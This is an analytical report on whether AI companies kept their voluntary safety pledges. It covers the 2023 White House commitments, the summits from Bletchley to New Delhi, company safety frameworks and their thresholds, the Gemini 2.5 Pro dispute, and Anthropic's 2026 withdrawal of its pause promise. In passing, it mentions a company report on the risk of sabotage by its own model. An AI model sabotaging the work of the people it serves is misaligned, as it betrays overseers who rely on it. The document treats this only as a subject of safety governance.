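The same difficulty affects most of the other scores. Adobe red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but received no point for internal red-teaming because its documents did not make clear which risks it tested for. Meta, by contrast, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave points for helpful steps but deducted none for harmful ones.

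Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because it had extended its bounty programme to problems with its models. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, said in July 2024 that the programme excluded such problems, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A later change to the programme does not explain the disagreement, because the document that Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI should have lost at least one point.

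Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The study excluded press reports and judged OpenAI's red-teaming by what the company had published about a different model, o1, so OpenAI could get full marks for red-teaming even if it had rushed its tests of GPT-4o.

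Public reporting is the main exception, because the companies promised to publish these reports. A company that publishes no report on a model covered by the pledge has broken its promise, whatever it does in private. Together, the companies earned 72 of 112 points (64%), and only Anthropic earned all seven of its possible points.

| What the company reported | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | 16 |
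| How people should not use it | 15 |
| Its limitations | 12 |
| How people should use it | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps it attract customers. Fewer than a third published the results of their safety evaluations, though the companies had promised the White House they would. The scope clause may excuse some that didn't, since a company's best model could still be behind the industry's frontier. That would not help Microsoft much, because it was offering some of the world's most advanced models through its partnership with OpenAI.

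The companies mostly kept the promises that also served their business and often neglected those that could embarrass them, as one would expect from the research on commitment devices.

### No score from before the pledge

The study by Wang and colleagues measures, imperfectly, whether companies did what they pledged, but it provides very little evidence about whether the pledge caused them to do it. The researchers did not score the companies as they were before signing, and they scored no companies that had stayed out of the pledge. If OpenAI would already have scored 75% in June 2023, for example, the pledge could explain at most eight points of its 83%, and none if OpenAI would have made those improvements anyway.

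Their search also covered everything since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn a point for something it had finished before it signed. Kahn wrote four days after the announcement that the companies were mostly already publishing their systems' capabilities and limitations and doing some of the security testing.

A researcher could still build a baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, many of which should survive in web archives. The work would be tedious, but it would give a much better idea of what changed.

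A few changes clearly came after the pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that did not exist in July 2023, examine their new models before release. But only these two of the sixteen companies earned the point for sharing information with the government, and the institute's request may have mattered more than a promise from the year before.

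The scores also stop at the end of 2024, so they cover none of the models the companies released in 2025 and 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites the study. Newer scoring work assesses the safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the frameworks' wording was often too vague to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

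### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the ceremony, four of the seven original signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models, as Ee and O'Brien noted. The founders were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The pledge commits companies to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, and the founders did this by creating the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

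Four competitors could not have set up an association in five days, so they must have planned it earlier. Their chief executives had attended a White House meeting on AI that May. The government may have asked for a forum, or the companies may already have been planning one and put it in the pledge because it was easy to promise. Either way, the Forum is one of the more likely examples of something the negotiations caused or at least hastened.

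By the end of 2024, the Forum's six members were the six highest-scoring companies, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten. Part of this gap exists because membership itself earned companies points on two indicators about sharing information. Without those indicators, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it has another cause.

The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for the September group. But the July group consists of the Forum's six members and Inflection, so this is nearly the same as comparing Forum members with non-members. Inflection, which signed early and had not joined the Forum, scored only 37%. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early led to higher scores.

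Selection is a more likely explanation. The White House approached the leading developers first and wrote the text with them in mind. These companies had large safety teams, published long reports on their models and had the most to lose from a scandal. Several of the later signatories mainly sold software or services, and some of the indicators hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing practices.

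The Forum could still have helped its members improve. It published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Comparing Amazon and Meta before and after they joined could show whether the reports worked, but the study has only one score for each company.

### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, stating a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The current commitments include work on "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use chatbots, so a company and its critics can each choose the meaning that suits them.

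They also want commitments to fit the company. Asking a company that trains no models to guard model weights makes little sense. But tailoring would make companies harder to compare, since outsiders could compare the sixteen only because all of them had accepted nearly the same text. Writing one set of commitments for each type of company would still allow comparisons within each type.

Finally, they recommend public verification, for example a report six months after signing in which each company explains what it did under each commitment and which of those steps it would not have taken otherwise. Companies would probably describe their own work favourably, but outsiders could check specific claims. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its voluntary commitments and the steps it had taken on each. Salesforce also published a progress report, in which it claimed credit for a bounty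 programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

Some later pledges fit this advice better than others. In September 2024, before the study came out, the Biden administration obtained commitments on AI-generated sexual images, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft to suit their platforms. The electricity pledge of March 2026 was no better on verification than the 2023 text.

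### The case that the commitments helped

Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step, because the government could get them faster than it could pass a law, and could see how early versions of possible rules worked in practice. Shannon Kellogg, who ran public policy at Amazon, called them a foundation for the company's work with policymakers in the United States and abroad. Amazon had an interest in praising a voluntary system, but some of the praise is plausible. Ee and O’Brien suggested that White House support for sharing safety information might ease companies' fears that sharing it would break competition law. If those fears were an obstacle to sharing, the public endorsement would have been useful even without penalties.

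The commitments also gave other governments a starting point. The White House consulted twenty governments while developing the pledge, including Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit the following year. Red-teaming, security for model weights and information sharing all reappeared in later voluntary texts. The companies had already accepted these ideas in public, so refusing to discuss them again would have been awkward.

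The link to binding rules is weaker. The administration later described the commitments as a basis for Biden's executive order, but the White House fact sheet for the July event, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, already mentions plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The government was already working on stronger measures when the companies signed, so the pledge may have supplied some of the content of those measures without being the reason for them.

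The Biden administration called the commitments a "bridge to government action". When Trump withdrew Biden's executive order on AI, the companies were left with a promise that was meant to last only until regulation replaced it. Chris Painter of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing could not be enough forever and that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

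## The Seoul safety commitments and the summits that followed

On 2 November 2023, three months after the White House ceremony, British prime minister Rishi Sunak closed a two-day summit at Bletchley Park by announcing a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Companies made their strictest safety promises at Seoul, and by New Delhi they were making promises about other things.

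### Government testing after Bletchley

Nobody has published the terms of the Bletchley agreement, and the official accounts of it differ. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral "recognised the importance of bringing together governments" and developers. The UK government's summary of the whole summit is stronger, saying that countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A company could do what the chair's statement describes without giving any government a model to test.

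In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving Britain's AI Safety Institute access first. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Some people with contacts at the British institute heard that the report was wrong and that more companies were sharing models than it suggested. Outsiders couldn't check either account, because companies keep their unreleased models secret.

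There is better evidence for 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, lists who tested recent models before release. Six of the companies it grades were at Bletchley:

| Company | Model | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute |
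| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | UK and US institutes, several private groups |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three private groups |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Several private groups |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | None specified |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned in public |

Only two of the six entries, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, name a government tester. Both companies had also signed testing agreements with the American institute. Google's entry may be incomplete, since the company has said elsewhere that the UK institute tests its models.

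Olson reported in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (2025) that Sunak thinks companies like OpenAI are "working really well" with the testers in London and that governments should not regulate. He may be right about OpenAI, but a voluntary system depends on companies offering their models for testing, and there is no public sign that xAI or Mistral did so for these models.

### What the companies accepted at Seoul

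The Seoul text of May 2024 is much more specific. Its core is a series of steps for dealing with dangerous models. Suppose a company decides it could not tolerate a model able to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. The company must then test for this ability before release and, "as appropriate", during training. If a model reaches that threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights. It may continue only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it must not develop or deploy the model.

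The company also has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of situations it would find intolerable. The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published ends with a requirement that matters greatly to outsiders: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

The Seoul commitments built directly on the White House commitments. All eight White House commitments reappear in one sentence of the Seoul text, in their original order, as "current best practices" that the companies promise to follow. The Seoul text also adds the frameworks and thresholds.

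The Seoul text is, however, weaker on government testing than Sunak's account of Bletchley. Companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate". They also have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company could therefore give governments no access to its models and still meet this commitment by disclosing that.

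According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. These would have made companies much easier to compare, but at the end of 2025 each company was still using its own.

### Who published a framework

The companies had just under nine months, until the Paris summit of February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Four more companies joined the original sixteen after Seoul: Nvidia, the coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

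The timing suggests that the pledge changed what companies did. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR listed all twelve. Some of the other nine companies might have written a framework eventually, but so many probably would not have done so within months of one another without a common deadline.

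No company joined the list between March and December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, and its index doesn't cover the other four. Companies that missed the deadline apparently had little reason to publish later, perhaps because the summit had passed and nobody was going to raise the matter at the next one.

Mistral is the most awkward case because it is a French company and the deadline was a summit in Paris. When it received a failing grade in the index, Mistral told Axios that the grading penalised developers who release their models' weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to build. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the company's warning against a handful of firms deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".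 This argument about who should control AI is serious, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish a document it had promised, when Meta published one while also releasing its models' weights.

None of the three Chinese signatories on METR's list had published a framework either. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul, also have none, so signing made no visible difference among these companies. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers signed a separate domestic text that includes a promise to assess models for safety before making them public (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

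In March 2025, METR still listed xAI's framework as a draft. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published the final framework late, on 20 August (Future of Life Institute, 2025), more than six months after the Paris summit. TIME reported that at the end of August xAI had still not published a safety report on Grok 4.

Whether xAI met the deadline depends on whether a draft counts. Companies agreed at Seoul to publish a framework, and the text does not mention drafts. But if a draft were enough, a company could meet the deadline while putting off every difficult decision in the framework.

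The Seoul Commitment Tracker from The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, was stricter than METR's list because it graded what the companies' documents contained, not only whether they existed. According to the group's press release of 19 February 2025, reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to live up to every component of the promise. The release named Mistral, xAI and Meta, although Meta had published a framework.

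### From a document to a promise to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how much of the Seoul text made it into the twelve frameworks. Combining its counts gives this result:

| Stage | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the Seoul commitments | 20 | 100% |
| Published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| Set capability thresholds in it | 9 | 45% |
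| Also gave conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon and xAI gave conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic gave them only for halting development. The third row may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk or by the setting in which people use a model. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, which METR does not count as having capability thresholds, could argue that they defined thresholds in one of these other ways.

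Even frameworks that cover the same topics differ in how firmly they commit the company. Meta wrote in its framework that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI wrote that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures in its framework. Continuing to develop such a model would therefore break Meta's commitment but arguably not xAI's.

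### SaferAI's assessment

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues examined the wording of the frameworks in far more detail. Most of the researchers were from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The team scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

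Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% on naming who makes decisions and 0% on audits, while another does the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied the stronger half of both would score 60%. Across all 65 criteria, this combined score was 54%, three times the median:

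| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies often defend thin frameworks by saying that the science is young. That is a reasonable defence of low scores on analysing risks, where even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, but a much weaker defence of low scores on governance. A company can appoint an executive responsible for risk without any new science, yet the median score on this criterion was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

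Unlike Wang and colleagues, SaferAI used a standard that no AI company had agreed to meet, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its Seoul promise. The researchers also scored what companies had written, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document.

Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and this finding does count against the companies under the Seoul commitments. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. The companies had agreed that people should be able to assess whether a threshold had been breached, which this wording usually prevents.

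To prove a breach, an outsider has to establish where the threshold lies, that a model reached it, what the company then had to do, and that it failed to do it. Compare two invented promises:

- "If our model raises beginners' success rate on a listed laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points, we will not release it until an outside tester confirms that our safeguards work."
- "If our model poses a severe risk, we may consider pausing its release, as appropriate."

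Suppose tests show a rise of 15 points and the company releases the model without calling in a tester. That would break the detailed promise on the day of release, but under the vague one the company could reply that the risk was not severe, or that it had considered a pause and decided against it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important actions, including pausing development. It was also often unclear who made the final decision.

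Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. If one company releases a model without strong safeguards, another can argue that its equally dangerous model adds little to existing public risk. Each release could then lower the standard for the next without any company breaking a written rule.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A good framework still has to affect what a company does when it has a model ready to release, and the companies' own accounts are limited evidence of whether it does. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Google said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially done so, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. OpenAI was among the first to have a framework, so its answer may reflect stricter self-assessment more than slower work. The institute's grading sheet also lists Google's implementation as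 in progress.

The best-documented test of whether companies kept their pledges came in 2025. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety tests, describing the model as better than its competitors by "meaningful margins". On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who ran product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run the tests, but that the release was "experimental" and a report would follow when the model went into full production. Days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

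Google published a model card, the document in which it describes a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. TIME found only a brief section on safety in it. On 28 April Google published a fuller version, in which it reported that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them. According to Fortune (2025), Google did not answer when reporters asked that April whether the British or American institute had examined the model, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

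On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, whose signatories later rose to 63 and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

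Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also gave TIME more detail than it had given reporters in April, saying it had shared the model with three private testing groups (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and, only after the release, with the British institute.

How strong the case against Google is depends on the clause:

| Seoul commitment | What Google did | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
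| Assess risks before deploying a model | Said it had tested before release, and published detailed results 34 days after | Outsiders can't tell |
| Be publicly transparent about how it carries out the commitments | Brief card after 22 days, fuller one after 34 | The text sets no date |
| Explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing its models | Did not answer in April, answered about the British institute on 29 August | At best kept about five months late |

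PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the clause on assessing risks, but the letter of the clause on explaining the role of governments. This was a fair reading before Google replied in August. The reply weakens it, though an email to a magazine five months after the release is a poor form of public transparency.

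The weakest part of Google's defence is calling the model "experimental". If a company can offer a model to hundreds of millions of people without counting it as deployed, the promise to assess risks before deployment protects almost nobody. The letter's first demand was that Google treat any publicly accessible model as deployed.

Google also confirmed in its reply that the British institute received the model only after the public did. The Seoul text allows this, but Sunak had said at Bletchley that governments and companies would work together on testing models before release.

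In February 2025, OpenAI also released a tool, Deep Research, 22 days before publishing its safety report. It published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were more capable, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI had a reasonable case. Nolan also reported that Meta was criticized for a Llama 4 model card about as thin as Google's first one.

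Google seems to have faced few consequences from the complaint. Peter Kyle, technology minister when the model came out, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration. Google has since named its private testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which addresses part of the complaint. It also told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to that model after the final safety tests, and had not mentioned them in the model card.

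### Why the deadline worked better

The commitment to publish a framework by the Paris summit had a deadline, and anyone could check online whether a company had met it. Twelve of twenty companies (60%) had published at least a draft within weeks of that deadline. The companies also committed to being transparent about each model, but with no set date, and Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all drew criticism over transparency within a few months. Nobody has counted every release by every signatory, so there is no exact compliance rate to compare with the 60%. But these four are among the best-resourced companies, and all had written frameworks.

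The deadline probably helped because critics could complain once it passed. METR and the Midas Project could each list which companies had met it and which had not. When a commitment to publish a report has no deadline, a company can always say the report is on its way, as Google did in April 2025.

The other likely reason is that a framework is easier to deliver. It takes little effort to write, and the company chooses what goes into it. Having to publish a report on the day of release could hold back a product that is otherwise ready, and Google had said publicly that it wanted the model in people's hands "asap". Since the easier duty was also the one with a deadline, we can't tell from these cases how much of the difference was due to the deadline. A harder promise with a deadline, such as publishing test results on the day of every release, would separate the two effects. The parliamentarians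 asked Google for something close to this, a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models.

A deadline also doesn't improve the quality of what companies publish. xAI produced a draft, and Cohere's framework, which scored 8%, focuses more on malware, discrimination and insecure code than on catastrophes. A company rushing to meet a deadline may publish whatever it can agree on internally by then.

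### Paris and New Delhi

By the time the frameworks were due, the governments involved had turned to other subjects. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the same week Kyle announced a change of direction for Britain's institute, which became the AI Security Institute, and spoke of helping to "unleash AI and grow the economy", as Fortune (2025) reported. The companies accepted no new safety text in Paris comparable to Seoul's, and the summit mattered to their safety pledges mainly as the deadline for the frameworks.

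The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did produce new pledges. On 19 February the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced a voluntary framework that leading foreign and Indian companies had adopted, according to The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). Under its two parts, the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, as Fortune (2026) reported, and to strengthen the evaluation of models in different languages.

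India's technology ministry wanted the usage data as evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The data could be very useful to a government trying to work out which jobs AI is changing. Testing in more languages also has some safety value, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But neither pledge requires a company to hold back a model. Both also fit the companies' commercial interests, since usage figures can advertise a product and a model that works well in Hindi has more customers.

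TIME found that the New Delhi text did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the focus of the summits moved over the series from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world effects.

| Summit | What companies promised | What became of the earlier promise |
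|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Government testing before release, on Sunak's account | |
| Seoul, 2024 | Frameworks, thresholds and no intolerably dangerous models | Outside testing became a matter of "as appropriate" |
| Paris, 2025 | No comparable safety text | Twelve of twenty had published frameworks by the following month |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Usage data and evaluation in more languages | Frameworks and thresholds received no overt mention |

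Only Seoul clearly built on an earlier pledge, the White House text. New Delhi in effect replaced one subject with another. Nobody cancelled the Seoul commitments, but with no new deadline and no review at the next summit, a company that ignored them had little to fear from the hosts. The idea of government testing returned in the American framework of August 2026, whose terms the administration also kept private.

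Some companies have since backed away from the strictest part of the Seoul text. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Still, seven months earlier, these four were among the six companies whose frameworks contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

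Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments depends on how broadly one reads the clause that lets companies change their "approaches". The clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. A narrow reading lets a company change only how it keeps risks below its thresholds, while a broad one also lets it stop keeping them there. The governments that announced the commitments would be the natural judges, but they have turned to other priorities.

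Companies have continued to update their frameworks even as the summits have paid less attention to them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions shortly before the 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute links these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, where rules now require large developers to have such documents.

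## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic was one of the four companies that had weakened or dropped a promise to pause by July 2026. Its change is unusually easy to trace because it published the old policy, the new one and its reasons. When Anthropic accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024, its safety framework already contained a similar promise to stop. It removed that promise in February 2026, so its own rules no longer fully match its pledge to governments.

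### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other company had one. The policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. For example, a model that could help people with modest resources make a biological weapon needed ASL-3, which includes both filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, as quoted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

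The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, it added a footnote that also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

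Anthropic also loosened smaller rules around the time they began to apply. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Both changes appear in the revision log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). To its credit, the company reported the late tests itself.

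The promise still seems to have changed what Anthropic did. In a post explaining the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons to meet its ASL-3 standard. It also described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. A company has reason to praise its own policy, but Anthropic attributes specific work to the promise, and the summit pledges offer few equally clear examples.

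### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The main differences are:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if safeguards fall short, with an exception for careless competitors | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own duty at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
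| AI that does AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No such duty, and a higher threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Dropped without explanation |
| Publication | Reports on individual models | Adds a report on overall risk every three to six months and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its safety officer, its anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

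An appendix contains what remains of the promise to pause. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The last row below is not in the appendix but follows from the other three:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
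| All competitors at this level can make such an argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and one competitor is careless | None |

Amodei has since written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the last row may describe the usual situation. Anthropic would also lose the most by pausing in that situation.

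Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. In this version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Like "may consider" in other companies' frameworks, this wording makes a breach almost impossible to prove.

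The later versions are stricter in some ways and looser in others. Anthropic now has to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, and the trust must approve the outside reviewers. But in version 3.0 Anthropic promised the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted copy.

### Anthropic's reasons and the timing

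Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, but by the time longer laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

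Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version. They came to see it more favourably because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest revision to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause.

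The critics' best evidence is the timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later the company removed the threshold and the requirement. It had kept the promise while the safeguards were affordable, but withdrew it as the next ones were becoming expensive or impossible.

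In Anthropic's defence, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which probably covered some of the same ground. It also gave notice of the change before any model had clearly passed the threshold, which is better than changing the rule afterwards. But it gave up the promise because less careful rivals might go ahead while it paused, a situation that it conceded "has not yet arisen".

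The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise, for example, could not get back the years worked there before the change. The company followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it broke no written rule, but this is little comfort to people who thought the promise was meant for when keeping it became hard.

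### Pausing alone and pausing together

Anthropic's argument about competition resembles the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In this invented example, companies A and B each decide whether to pause. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing and 8 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had paused.

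If A promises to pause no matter what, B gets 6 by pausing and 8 by continuing, so it continues. If A promises to pause only if B does, B gets 6 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it pauses. This is a good argument for Anthropic's appendix, since a conditional promise gives a rival a reason to cooperate that an unconditional one does not.

However, B has to believe A's promise, and A has to be able to see whether B has paused. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. One of its two promises to delay also applies only if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, so a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

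A penalty could solve the problem without conditions. If it lowers each company's payoff from continuing by 3, that payoff falls from 8 to 5 when the other company pauses, and from 2 to −1 when the other continues. Pausing is then better in both cases. A penalty of 1 would be too small, because continuing while the other company pauses would still yield 7, compared with 6 for pausing. A law could impose the full penalty of 3 on both companies. A company that has made only a voluntary pledge can revise it openly and may face a much smaller penalty.

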